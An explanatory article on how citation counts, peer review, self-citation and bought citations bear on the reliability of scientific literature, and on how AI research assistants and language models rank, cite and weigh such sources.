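# How AI research assistants should weigh self-referential and low-scrutiny literature

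## What citations, peer review and AI research assistants do

AI research assistants are language models with search tools that find, summarise or check published work. Suppose a user asks one whether a food supplement lowers blood pressure, and it returns a dozen supporting papers with several hundred citations among them. The user needs to know how strong this evidence is. The paper and citation counts would look the same whether the papers came from twelve separate trials, from one laboratory whose members supplied most of the citations, or from journals that accepted them with hardly any checking.

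### Why authors cite

A citation is both the entry in a paper's reference list and the passage in the text that points to it. A citation count is the number of later works in a particular database that list a given work among their references. People who judge research by these counts assume that each citing author used a method or finding from the earlier work. Bornmann and Leibel (2025) conclude in *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias* that many citations do not meet this assumption.

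In 1975 Chubin and Moitra sorted citations into six types, which *Scaling In, Not Up?* (2026) reproduces. A later author who cites one of the supplement papers may build directly on its result, borrow a statistical method from it for another subject, or mention it as a separate finding that agrees with the new one. The author may also list it as related work without comment, correct part of it, or reject it entirely. Each of these, even a rejection, adds one to the paper's citation count.

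Perfunctory citations, which merely mention a paper, are common. In earlier reviews that Bornmann and Leibel draw on, they made up as much as 50% of all citations, and persuasive citations made up as much as 40%. *Core Elements in the Process of Citing Publications* (2017) describes persuasive citations as attempts to win the reader over, mostly by naming prestigious colleagues.

The best direct evidence comes from the citing authors. Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020), in *Status drives how we cite*, asked researchers who had published in 2015 about two references from their own papers. The 9,380 respondents rated 17,154 references on a scale from 1 (the paper would have been much the same without it) to 5 (it motivated the entire project). About 54% of the references scored 1 or 2. Authors may misremember what influenced them, but outsiders are a poor substitute. *What Do Citation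 Counts Measure?* (2019), a review of such studies, describes limited agreement between authors' stated reasons for citing and the reasons that independent readers inferred. An assistant that classifies a citation from the sentence around it has to infer the reason as those readers did.

Researchers make some citations as a courtesy or a tactic. *A Probe into Causes of Non-citation Based on Survey Data* (2015) reports a survey of about 200 researchers, of whom 26% said they would cite people to stay on good terms with them, 32% would cite a journal's papers to please its editors, and 11% would copy references from someone else's list. These are shares of researchers who admit to a motive, and the share of citations made for that motive may be much smaller.

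Citations also contain plain mistakes. Bornmann and Leibel report that most studies of citation errors put the rate between 10% and 20%. These errors include wrong or incomplete references and cited works that do not support the statement attached to them. In a social science article with 34 references, three to six would be faulty.

Several hundred citations are good evidence that other researchers know of the supplement papers. Someone has to read the citing works to learn how many of those researchers relied on the result or tested it.

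### Why databases disagree about one paper

A paper's citation count depends on who compiles it. Crossref is a nonprofit registry where publishers obtain a permanent identifier, the DOI, for each paper and deposit its details, often including its references. Crossref's count for a paper is the number of deposited references it has matched to the paper's DOI. Crossref does not clean or correct what publishers send, as Borrego and Urbano (2025) explain in *OpenAlex*, so omissions and errors pass into the databases that use its data.

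OpenAlex, one of those databases, is free and open and held 271 million works in November 2025. It combines Crossref's data with data from a discontinued Microsoft index and other sources. It keeps a reference only if the cited work has its own record, and 64% of its records have no references. Borrego and Urbano compared one article with its OpenAlex record and found that the record listed five of the article's nine references. One of the four missing references was to a book that OpenAlex does hold.

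Google Scholar's software indexes the full text of articles, books, reports and theses across the web, which gives it much wider coverage but less control over quality. Semantic Scholar, a search engine from the Allen Institute for AI, combines publishers' data with references that its software extracts from the text of papers.

The largest gaps in citation counts come from how databases handle versions of the same work, which may exist as a preprint, a conference paper and a journal article. Google Scholar tends to merge the versions and add up their citations, while OpenAlex often keeps separate records. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models, has 206,819 citations in Google Scholar, about 32 times the 6,466 in OpenAlex, according to *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026).

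A single database can hold conflicting citation counts for the same article. Borrego and Urbano found two OpenAlex records for one article in the journal *Nature*. One record wrongly listed PubMed, an index of medical literature, as the place of publication and showed 66,550 citations. The record under *Nature* showed 3,729, close to the 3,473 on the journal's own website. An assistant that used whichever record came first could be wrong by a factor of about 18, with no sign of the error.

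These are extreme cases, and the differences shrink over large sets of papers. *Analysing the coverage of the University of Bologna's bibliographic and citation metadata* (2025) reports an average of 36.05 citations per item for the university's publications in Scopus, 34.71 in Web of Science (both commercial databases) and 35.34 in the open index OpenCitations. Counts for single papers differ more. Among 120,323 papers on transport research in *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), OpenAlex had the higher count for about 59% and Crossref for about 7%, and the two agreed exactly for 25%. When a user asks about a particular paper, an assistant that gives a count should therefore name the database and the date, look for duplicate records, and compare papers only within one database.

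### What peer review checks

In peer review, an editor sends a manuscript to a few specialists, who advise whether to accept it, send it back for changes or reject it. Large computer science conferences do the same. NeurIPS (2026), one of the main machine learning conferences, asks its reviewers to judge quality (whether the work is technically sound and its claims well supported), clarity, significance and originality. Two of these four criteria have little to do with whether the result is true.

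Review rules also limit how much reviewers are expected to check. NeurIPS expects reviewers of theoretical papers to examine the core arguments but not to verify every line of a proof. Its guidelines for papers on evaluations and datasets do not require reviewers to read the supplementary material, which often contains the details of an experiment (NeurIPS, 2026).

Peer reviewers usually don't see a paper's raw data or code. Journals rarely require authors to submit either, so a statistical reviewer can judge whether the described method is suitable but cannot vouch for the programming, according to *Peer review of clinical and translational research manuscripts*. Reviewers also seldom ask for them. In interviews for *Open science practices among early-career human-computer interaction researchers in the US*, most of those who had reviewed papers did not request data or code because the conferences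 did not require it. Even when authors supply code, reviewers may not check it. In *Reproducibility and replicability in research* (Chakravorti, Koneru and Rajtmajer, 2025), one engineer reported being unwilling to run code under time pressure.

An experiment at the medical journal *Anaesthesia* gives some idea of the harm this does. Between June 2023 and February 2024, its editors asked for anonymised patient-level data whenever a randomised trial went out for review. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) analysed 68 of these manuscripts. Fifty-three had no statement on whether the data were available, yet the editors received data for 59 when they asked. For six trials, the authors then reported errors in their own manuscripts, prompted only by the request. Bramley did not rerun the analyses, so there may have been more errors.

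Earlier, Carlisle (2020) had examined 526 trials submitted to the same journal and judged that 73 of them, or 14%, contained false data. He detected more false data when he had individual patients' data, which a reviewer who sees only the manuscript lacks. This is one specialist's judgement at one journal, and rates elsewhere may differ. After *The Lancet* retracted a Covid-19 study that its editor, Richard Horton, called a fabrication, he said that peer review was never intended to detect outright deceit.

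A preprint is a paper made public before or without peer review, usually on a server such as arXiv or SSRN. Many preprints later pass review at a journal or conference, sometimes with changed results, so an assistant that finds one should look for a later version. Others never go to a journal, but readers who reuse their code or data still examine them closely. The label "preprint" means only that no editor had commissioned reviews of that version when it appeared.

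### Circular support and missing scrutiny

The dozen supplement papers could have two problems that people often confuse, circular support and low scrutiny. Literature is self-referential when most of its support comes from citations within the same group of authors or journals, whether or not anyone intends to mislead. It is low-scrutiny when it was published with little or no expert checking. The two problems often occur together, for instance when a group of authors cite one another in predatory journals, which take fees and skip the checks they promise. Either can also occur alone.

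A literature can be self-referential even when it is closely scrutinized. For example, three hospitals might treat nearly all the known patients with a rare disease. Their doctors would write almost everything on the subject and cite one another because there is hardly anyone else to cite. Even if their journals demanded the patient data and had a statistician rerun each analysis, the literature would still be self-referential. If the three hospitals shared a faulty diagnostic test, no citation from outside the group would reveal it.

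The manual of the statistical software R comes close to the opposite case. It is the most cited of the OpenAlex records that lack references, and Borrego and Urbano class it as grey literature, meaning a document issued outside the usual channels of academic publishing. It did not need to pass a journal's reviewers. Its citations are not circular, because they come from researchers in unconnected fields who used the software for their own work (Bramley, for one, analysed the *Anaesthesia* trials in R). The case is only approximate because those users do test the software in practice.

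A claim can be true even if its support is circular or it was never peer reviewed. The three hospitals may be right about the disease, and R does compute averages correctly. A user who discovers either problem has less evidence for the claim than they thought, but no new evidence against it.

The two problems need different remedies, though. When support is circular, an assistant has to look for a result from outside the group, because more citations from the same group don't help. If nobody has checked a paper, the assistant has to examine its methods, data and arithmetic. Finding a second unreviewed paper does little to make up for the missing check.

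### Where counts and venue names enter an assistant's work

An assistant's work has six stages, though products divide it differently. A deep research agent, which plans many searches by itself and writes a long report from the results, may go through the stages several times.

| Stage | What the assistant does | How a citation count or venue name can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Turns the question into queries for a search engine or database | The engine may place much-cited papers first; the query may admit only certain journals |
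| Rank | Orders the results and keeps the top ones | As an explicit part of the score, or through language models' own preference for much-cited papers |
| Read | Extracts findings from abstracts or full texts | The count and the journal's name often stand next to the text and can affect how the model rates it |
| Combine | Decides which findings agree and how much weight each gets | Twelve papers may pass for twelve studies; a famous journal may settle a conflict |
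| Write | Drafts the answer and attaches references | A phrase such as "a highly cited study" hands the signal on to the user |
| Verify | Compares the draft with its sources | A well-known venue may stand in for a look at the evidence |

Ranking matters because an assistant never reads the papers it drops at that stage. *The Next Phase of Scientific Fact-Checking* (Deng, Wang and Stevenson, 2025) points out that search systems for scientific claims mostly order papers by how close their wording or meaning is to the query, and often overlook rigour. The researchers instead ranked a collection of 500,000 abstracts by the sum of two scores: one model's rating of how close each abstract was to a claim, and a second model's estimate of how likely the abstract was to support or refute it. The share of the relevant evidence that reached the top five rose from 57% to 63%. For a claim about a gene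 variant and Alzheimer's disease, one relevant paper rose from 302nd place to 27th, which is still too low for an assistant that reads only the first twenty.

This method finds papers relevant to the claim, but it does not separate careful papers from careless ones. To do that, Deng and colleagues propose also using signals such as peer-review status, citation impact and venue reputation. They add that journals have retracted some widely cited studies. A ranking that uses these signals also reflects the courtesy citations, duplicate records and unexamined data behind them.

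When an assistant reads a paper, it matters which section it quotes. Deng and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o search 22 full papers for evidence on the Alzheimer's claim and mark whether each piece was the paper's own or came from a work it cited. Most of the cited evidence was in the introductions, while the papers' own evidence was more often in the results and conclusions. The sample is small, and GPT-4o, now an old model, put some passages in the wrong section, but the pattern fits how scientists write. An assistant that takes a sentence from an introduction and credits it to that paper can count one finding twice, once for the original paper and once for the paper that repeated it.

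Writing and verification do not reliably correct such errors. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a common design in which one AI agent writes the report and another reviews it. The reviewing agent often works from the same evidence as the writing agent, so it can confirm that the draft is consistent and still miss a mistake from an earlier stage. If the search returned twelve papers from one laboratory, the reviewing agent gets the same twelve papers and finds that the draft cites them correctly.

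## What a citation count says about reliability, and how AI assistants use it

Researchers have tested whether a high citation count is a sign that a paper's result is right. They compared citation counts with two things that matter more to a reader: whether a finding holds up when someone repeats the study, and whether the paper's statistics are correct.

### Citations and replication

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, looked up the Google Scholar citation counts of 80 papers whose studies three large projects had repeated with new data. The papers came from leading psychology and economics journals and from *Nature* and *Science*. A paper counted as replicated if the new study found a statistically significant effect (a p-value of 0.05 or lower) in the same direction. Forty of the 80 papers met this standard.

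By the end of 2019, the papers that failed had on average 153 more citations than those that passed, or about 16 more a year, after allowing for which project they came from. For comparison, a typical recent paper in *Nature* received about 44 citations a year at the time, and one in any of the three psychology journals received between three and six.

The study's press release described the failed papers as "cited 153 times more". The statistician Andrew Gelman pointed out in a blog post, *nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024), that 153 is the difference between two average citation counts, not a ratio. An assistant that summarised the press release would repeat the mistake.

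Carol Ting, whose letter prompted Gelman's post, made the more serious objection that one failed replication does not make a finding false, and that a cut-off at 0.05 groups near misses with complete failures. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had also run the comparison without the cut-off, using the replication's effect size relative to the original. The gap was then smaller. A paper whose effect replicated at full size had 85 fewer citations than one whose effect disappeared entirely, and this difference just missed significance (p = 0.057).

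A commenter on the post asked how the projects chose their papers. If the organisers had picked studies that were both famous and doubtful, fame and failure to replicate would be correlated in the sample even if they were not in the wider literature. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy chose these three projects because they had objective selection rules, and left out others in which researchers picked the studies themselves. This reduces the problem, but 80 papers from top journals are still a small and unusual sample.

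Other analyses find no clear gap. Coupé and Reed (2021), in *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?*, report that Yang and colleagues (2020) found no difference in citations when they compared only the psychology papers that replicated with those that did not. Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, analysed 190 replication attempts. Papers with more citations were slightly more likely to replicate, but the estimate was uncertain and the data favoured no relation by about 13 to 1. All three analyses include papers from the same psychology project, so they are not independent. None of them gives a reason to trust a finding more because it has many citations. The stronger claim, that much-cited findings replicate less often, rests mainly on the sample of 80.

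At least one result supports citations as a sign of reliability. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* reports that reproducible models published between 2013 and 2020 had on average 3.4 more citations than non-reproducible ones, an advantage of about 30%. The advantage was less certain when the comparison included papers from before 2013. Reproducing a published model is also a different test from repeating an experiment with new data.

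Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that weak findings may attract citations because reviewers apply lower standards to interesting results, though they say they cannot test this with their data. Another of Gelman's commenters offered a simpler explanation: a surprising result is more likely than an ordinary one to be a fluke and gets more attention, so the pattern could appear even if reviewers treated every paper alike. In both explanations, the citation count measures how interesting a result is.

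### What happens to the count after a failed replication

A citation count would be more useful if studies were cited less after failing to replicate. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that the citation gap between studies that failed to replicate and those that replicated did not change significantly after the replication projects published their results. In a sample of later papers that cited the failed studies, they found that only 12% of the citations acknowledged the failure.

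Coupé and Reed examined 204 economics studies that other researchers had tried to replicate, with negative results for 54% of them. They matched as many as they could with unreplicated studies that had similar citation histories, and found no sign that a negative replication reduced later citations. But *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) reports that, among 228 psychology papers, a published failure to replicate was associated with an average citation decline of 14%, which grew over time. The disagreement may come partly from timing, since Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had as little as one year of citations after some of the replications, and the fields also differ.

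Even if the 14% figure is right, the drop would be hard to see in a paper's total citations. A paper that used to gain 100 citations a year would now gain 86, so its total would keep rising. An assistant that sees only the total cannot tell this paper from one that has passed every later test.

### Citations and statistical errors

Dougherty and Horne also used a much larger dataset of 45,144 articles in psychology and neuroscience, containing 667,208 statistical tests. The program statcheck had extracted the test results from each article and recalculated the p-values. In 12.6% of the articles, at least one recalculated p-value fell on the other side of the 0.05 threshold from the reported one. Most of these errors made a result look significant when it was not.

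Articles with such an error averaged 52.1 citations, and articles without one averaged 46.8. This small difference disappeared once Dougherty and Horne controlled for the year, the field, the journal's impact factor, and the number of authors and tests. Citation count and field together explained only about 2% of the variation in errors.

They then asked whether highly cited papers present stronger evidence. For each of about 300,000 significant results, they calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are if the effect exists with how probable they are if it does not. The strength of the evidence again barely varied with citation count.

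The journal's impact factor, the average number of citations to its recent papers, predicted reliability little better than citation counts did. Errors fell from about four per 100 tests in the lowest-ranked journals to just under two in the highest, with most of the drop among the lower-ranked journals. But the evidence for each significant result was slightly weaker in high-impact journals.

These measures are narrow. Statcheck checks only results in the main text that follow the standard psychology format, so it misses tables, and it does not distinguish a paper's central result from a minor one. A paper can also correctly report p-values from a badly designed experiment. The findings are therefore strong evidence that citations do not indicate careful reporting in these fields, but weaker evidence about quality in general.

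Other possible signs of quality are not much better. SCORE, a large American research program, sampled claims from 3,900 social and behavioural science papers and tested many of the claims. One of its reports, *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, compares repeatability with other potential indicators of credibility and finds a median correlation of 0.08, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

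### The case for citation counts

Dougherty and Horne describe earlier studies as showing weak or inconsistent links between citation counts and expert ratings. This weakens a possible defence of citation counts, that they reflect aspects of quality that experts consider but statcheck cannot measure.

That may be due to noise in the ratings as much as to flaws in citation counts. Dougherty and Horne cite an experiment at NeurIPS, which sent a random sample of submissions to two separate panels. The organisers estimated that 60% of decisions came from an arbitrary process, compared with 78% if decisions had been purely random. If two panels of experts barely agree, a citation count cannot closely match the judgments of either, even if it captures some real quality. Dougherty and Horne instead conclude that if reviewers cannot judge quality reliably, citation counts are unlikely to measure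 it reliably either, because they partly depend on reviewers' decisions. The noise in the ratings weakens one argument against citation counts, but it is not an argument in their favour.

A better defence of citation counts is that nearly all the papers in the replication studies had passed review at established journals. Counts indicate little about reliability among such papers, but they might still help to separate them from papers that no specialist has ever read. An assistant searching the open web finds both kinds, and the replication projects did not test whether counts help to tell them apart.

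A database can also return thousands of citation counts in seconds, while human forecasts take people and time for every claim. SCORE tested two methods of having groups of people predict which findings would replicate, and the methods were right 76% and 78% of the time on their best measures, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). None of the program's three automated methods was consistently effective. Speed explains why citation counts are popular, but they are useful only if they carry some information about whether a finding is reliable.

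Eugene Garfield, who created the Science Citation Index, held that citations reflect a work's "utility" and not its quality, according to *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*.

### How language models learn to prefer much-cited papers

Without search, a language model can name only papers it learned from its training text. A much-cited paper appears there many times, in reference lists, teaching materials and blogs. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checked the answers by hand. Among 81 papers that existed, the accuracy of the model's reference had a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of the citation count. Accuracy levelled off near 1,200 citations, and above that the model reproduced the details almost word for word.

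*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) measured what models recommend, which may differ from what they remember best. Naser asked ten models for references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, and looked up the resulting 69,557 references in Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. Some were invented. Among the real ones, the median citation count ranged from 359 for Kimi K2.5 to about 1,130 for GPT-5-nano, compared with 50 to 100 for the median paper in these fields.

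The models do favour famous papers, but the audit's design exaggerates how much. Every request was for either "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" references, and a human expert would also have answered with highly cited papers. The medians also leave out any reference that Naser could not match to a real paper. If models garble obscure papers more often, as Niimi's results suggest, leaving out those references raises the medians.

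The choice of models also limits the audit. Most were small and inexpensive, though DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2.5 are large, and all ten worked without search. The median rose from 743 for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to 1,036 for the newer GPT-5-mini, but fell from 743 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 to 362 for the newer Claude Haiku 4.5.

Algaba and colleagues (2025) had already found this preference in reference lists written by models. According to the summary in *Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2026), the models strongly favoured highly cited papers, along with more recent work, shorter titles and prestigious venues.

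Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the fairest comparison with human authors in *Citing Less Critically*. They took 1,746 papers from the 2025 meetings of three leading conferences on language processing and removed the sentences with citations, one at a time. Six models had to replace each missing sentence with a new one that cited the same number of real papers. The models saw the sentences before and after the gap, the section heading, and the paper's title, venue and year. The papers came out after the models' training ended, so the models could not remember the missing citations.

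For the same kind of citation, the models chose papers with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the papers human authors chose. For GPT-5.1, the figure was about 3.6. The difference is smaller than in Naser's audit, where the models' medians were 4 to 20 times the field's. It is also more convincing, because Liu and colleagues compared models with people who had the same gap to fill. As in Naser's audit, obscure or garbled references may have dropped out, because the researchers matched only 40% to 82% of the models' references to a database record, depending on the model, compared with 87% of the human ones.

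### Search and selection

An assistant with search does not have to rely on its memory, but the search engine may also favor highly cited papers. Even a small bonus for citations can change the results. Suppose a search engine rates each paper's relevance from 0 to 1 and adds 0.1 × log₁₀(citations + 1), where the added one ensures that papers with no citations also get a score.

| Paper | Relevance | Citations | Bonus | Total |
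|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original supplement trial | 0.80 | 900 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| Later trial that found no effect | 0.85 | 20 | 0.13 | 0.98 |

The later trial matches the query better but ranks lower. Twenty moderately relevant papers with several hundred citations each could push it out of the results that an assistant reads, and a reader could not tell from the answer that the trial was missing.

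Literature tools rank papers differently, and developers can change a tool's ranking formula without changing its name. A user who wants to know whether a tool's ranking uses citations or journal metrics should check its current documentation. Running the same query again with the results sorted by date can also show whether the default order places important recent papers too low to be noticed.

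When the model then chooses among the search results, details other than a paper's content can influence its choice. In one study, He gave four models an article's title and abstract with a list of 20 to 48 papers it cited, and asked for the ten most relevant. The listed papers' titles and abstracts stayed the same, but He replaced their authors' names with clearly male or clearly female ones. When one group outnumbered the other, papers with male names made up a larger share of GPT-4o's choices than of the list. The other models showed no consistent preference for male names, though some favoured them when they were the majority. With equal numbers of each, no model showed a significant bias.

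He did not vary citation counts, so the experiment cannot show how strongly a count would affect the choice. But it does show that a model asked to judge relevance may respond to parts of a record other than the title and abstract. A developer can guard against this by giving the model only those two parts at this stage.

### What human preferences reward

Developers also train models on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the ones they picked. If people preferred answers that cite famous papers, the model would learn to cite them.

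*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) examined how citations affect which AI answers people prefer. In its main dataset, 102 researchers made 12,249 comparisons of AI answers to scientific questions. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of sources raised an answer's chance of being preferred by 1.8 percentage points, while the same increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points.

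Here the number of citations means the number of references in the answer, not how often other papers have cited those sources, so the study does not show whether people reward famous sources. It found no significant effect of source age, which is loosely related to fame because older papers have had more time to collect citations. But both answers in each pair drew on the same set of retrieved documents, so their sources may not have differed much in fame. Human preferences could plausibly lead assistants to favor famous papers, but these data neither confirm that nor rule it out.

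Language models often replace people as judges in this kind of training. Hou and colleagues gave the same comparisons to four models, which could not open the cited sources. All four preferred varied sources more strongly than the researchers did, with effects of 5.2 to 7.5 percentage points. A model trained on such judgements might learn to spread its citations over many papers whether or not each adds anything.

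### How AI changes the way papers cite

Citations that disagree with earlier work, or contrast it with a newer method, are especially useful for checking a claim because they point to the opposing evidence. Liu and colleagues sorted the citations in their experiment into supporting, contrasting and merely mentioning. Contrasting citations made up 19% of those in the human sentences and between 11% and 17% of those in the models' sentences. Five of the six models wrote more supporting citations than the human authors.

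The models often turned criticism into neutral mention or praise. Where the human author had written a contrasting citation, the model's replacement was also contrasting in only 35% to 51% of cases, and it was supporting in 12.5% to 31%. The models changed supporting citations to contrasting ones in less than 8% of cases. Another language model classified the citations, which could have introduced errors, but it agreed moderately well with three human annotators. A second model, used as a check, found even fewer contrasting citations in the models' sentences.

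The loss of criticism and the preference for famous papers reinforce each other. Human authors tended to cite newer and less famous papers when they disagreed with earlier work than when they cited for background. The models' preference for much-cited papers was also strongest when the citation expressed disagreement. A researcher who let a model fill in the references on the supplement could end up citing the famous original trial with approval and omitting the recent trial that contradicts it.

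In the experiment, Liu and colleagues also used a network of 2.1 million researchers to measure how closely citing and cited authors were connected through joint papers. Human authors often cited people close to them, especially when they wanted support, while the models tended to choose more distant authors. In a field where a small group mostly cites itself, a model's suggestions might therefore help a reader find researchers outside the group, though probably the best-known ones.

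These results describe what models write when they see only one sentence on either side of a gap. A researcher using an assistant would normally supply more of the paper and edit the result, so published papers written with AI may show a smaller change. The six models are also from earlier generations than today's best models.

### Finding papers and believing them

Citation counts are still useful for finding papers. A much-cited paper is a good place to start, because the later works that cite it include many of its critics and most attempts to repeat it. Counts also show which claims are worth checking. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* uses them this way in simulations of psychology research, where a finding becomes a candidate for replication if it is roughly in the top 10% by citations. The paper also states that citations do not predict whether a finding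 will replicate.

A paper can be highly cited without anyone having checked its findings. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* identified 89 highly cited clinical studies and searched for later studies that could serve as replications. Only 24 had a replication that met the criteria. When an assistant finds a paper with 900 citations, it should look for a replication among the citing works and tell the user if it finds none.

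An assistant deciding whether to believe a finding can reasonably start with how often similar findings hold up. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), part of the SCORE program, reports that 49% of 164 papers replicated by the usual test of significance. If all an assistant knows about a finding is that it comes from one of the same journals, 49% is a reasonable estimate of its chance of replicating. Learning that the paper has 900 citations should hardly change that estimate.

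If one of SCORE's human panels is right 76% of the time, and equally good at recognising findings that will replicate and findings that will not, a favourable forecast from it raises the chance that a finding will replicate from 49% to about 75%. The starting chance is different in other fields, and a finding about a medical supplement may be more or less likely to replicate than one from a psychology experiment.

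For the supplement question, an assistant can sort one search by citations to find the main trials and another by date to find trials too new to have many citations. It should then ignore the counts and compare the trials on how many patients they had, how they assigned patients to groups, and whether they measured blood pressure the same way. If the assistant mentions that a trial is widely cited, it should also say how many of the citing papers tested the result.

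## Detecting self-citation, bought citations and false reference data

Before an assistant can say how many citing papers tested a result, it has to check whether those papers cite it and who wrote them. For example, some citations to a blood pressure trial may come from the trial's own authors. A company may have sold others, and some may be listed in a database but missing from the citing paper.

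Citation gaming is any practice meant to raise citation counts without a scholarly reason for the citations. An assistant can rarely find out what anyone intended, and most signs of gaming also appear in honest work or result from clerical error. It can still judge whether a citation shows outside interest in a paper.

### Self-citation

Self-citation is the easiest of the three to detect, because an assistant needs only the author lists of the two papers. *Scientific impact evaluation and the effect of self-citations* (2012) defines it as any citation between papers that share at least one author. In an example from *A standardized citation metrics author database annotated for scientific field*, a paper with 12 authors has 102 citations, and 24 of them come from papers by at least one of the 12, which leaves 78 from other people.

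Published rates of self-citation differ partly because researchers divide by different totals. Vincent-Lamarre and Larivière (2023), in *Are self-citations a normal feature of knowledge accumulation?*, separate the self-citation rate (the share of citations to a researcher's work that come from the researcher's own papers) from the self-reference rate (the share of references in a researcher's papers that point to the researcher's own work). They prefer the self-reference rate for judging behaviour, because nobody controls how often other people cite them. An assistant needs the self-citation rate to measure how much outside attention a paper has had.

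The self-citation rate also depends on which authors are counted. *Trends in self-citation rates in high-impact neurology, neuroscience, and psychiatry journals* (Rosenblatt, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a paper with three authors and 100 references. The first author wrote 5 of the cited works, the last author wrote 10, and at least one of the three wrote 18, so the first-author, last-author and any-author rates are 5%, 10% and 18%. In the journals studied, these rates averaged 4.0%, 8.2% and 14.4% for 2016–2020. For papers on clinical trials, the any-author rate was 21%.

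Among the top 100,000 authors in the standardized database, self-citations made up a median of 12.7% of citations received. Half of the authors fell between 8.6% and 17.7%, and only 1,085 had more than 40%. *Quantitative research assessment* (Ioannidis and Maniadis, 2023) gives thresholds for unusually high self-citation rates among the most cited 2% of authors in each field. It counts a citation as a self-citation if it comes from the researcher or any co-author of the cited paper.

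| Field | 5% of these authors exceed | 1% of these authors exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Physics and astronomy | 40.6% | 52.7% |
| Mathematics and statistics | 37.7% | 56.0% |
| Chemistry | 32.2% | 45.6% |
| Psychology and cognitive sciences | 22.7% | 30.5% |
| Clinical medicine | 22.1% | 29.3% |
| Economics and business | 16.6% | 24.2% |

A self-citation rate of 35% would be extreme for an economist but not for a physicist. Rates are also higher for new papers, because hardly anyone except their authors has had time to build on them. *Paper self-citation* (2025) quotes an earlier finding that self-citations make up 60% of the citations in the year of publication in biomedical research, chemistry and mathematics. Young researchers have high rates for the same reason, with a median that can be three times that of very senior authors, according to Ioannidis and Maniadis.

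### Recomputing a count and an h-index

The h-index is the largest number h for which a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. Suppose a researcher has seven papers with 100 citations in total, of which 25 are self-citations.

| Paper | All citations | Self-citations | Citations from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 6 | 34 |
| B | 22 | 4 | 18 |
| C | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| D | 9 | 3 | 6 |
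| E | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| F | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| G | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Counting all citations, six papers have at least six each and the seventh has only four, so the h-index is 6. Without self-citations, the top four papers have at least four each and the fifth has four, one short of what an h-index of 5 requires, so the h-index is 4. The citation count falls by a quarter and the h-index by a third. The 25% self-citation rate is high for a much-cited author in clinical medicine, though it would be less surprising early in a career.

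The h-index falls further because it depends on a few papers near the cut-off, such as E and F, while the extra citations to paper A don't affect it. Ioannidis and Maniadis therefore suggest dividing total citations by the square of the h-index. This ratio averages about 4, and a much lower value suggests that citations went to the papers where they would raise the h-index. In the example, the ratio is 100/36, or 2.8, and it rises to 75/16, or 4.7, without self-citations. In *Indicators of Small-Scale and Large-Scale Citation Concentration Patterns*, Evdaimon, Ioannidis and colleagues found that only 1% of about 1.5 million authors with at least 1,000 citations had a ratio below 2.45. Such low ratios were more common in chemistry and earth sciences, so a field's habits may explain some of them.

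For most researchers the correction is smaller than in this example. Vincent-Lamarre and Larivière estimate that self-citations add 3–5% to a researcher's h-index, or 8–15% when citations by co-authors of the cited papers count too. But in the most extreme cases, the h-index would be half as high without self-citations. *Using Google Scholar to predict self citation* (2014) reports a correlation of 0.997 between health economists' h-indices with and without self-citations, but also finds subgroups whose unadjusted figures are misleading. Schreiber found in *Self-citation corrections for the Hirsch index* that the effect can be drastic for younger scientists with a low h-index.

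Subtracting self-citations may not remove their whole effect. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) describes an estimate by Fowler and Aksnes that each self-citation leads to roughly 3.65 further citations from other people, possibly because it advertises the work. Researchers who often cite themselves may also do work that interests others, so self-citation may not cause all of these extra citations.

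Most self-citations seem relevant. Vincent-Lamarre and Larivière compared the wording of citing and cited abstracts and found a closer match for self-citations than for citations to other people's work. The match weakened sharply among researchers whose own work made up a large share of their references. A high self-citation rate is therefore a reason to check whether individual citations are relevant.

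### Bought citations

A citation mill sells citations in papers that other people appear to have written. The buyer is not an author of these papers, so checking for shared authors won't reveal the purchase. Bought citations also lower the buyer's self-citation rate. If the researcher in the example bought 50, the rate would fall from 25% to 17%, which is unremarkable in clinical medicine.

Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024) confirmed in *Google Scholar is manipulatable* that such sellers deliver. They invented a researcher who studied fake news, had ChatGPT write 20 articles that cited only one another, and posted them on preprint servers. Google Scholar credited the invented researcher with 380 citations, all self-citations. The team then bought 50 more from a company. These came from five papers, four of them in one special issue of a chemistry journal. The main text of two of the papers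 mentioned none of the works in the reference list, and that of the other three left out between 69% and 90% of them.

To find real cases, Ibrahim and colleagues collected 1.6 million Google Scholar profiles and looked for authors whose citations had risen at least tenfold in one year, and whose increase that year made up at least a quarter of their total citations. They found 1,016. They closely studied five of the most suspicious and compared each with a similar author in the same field.

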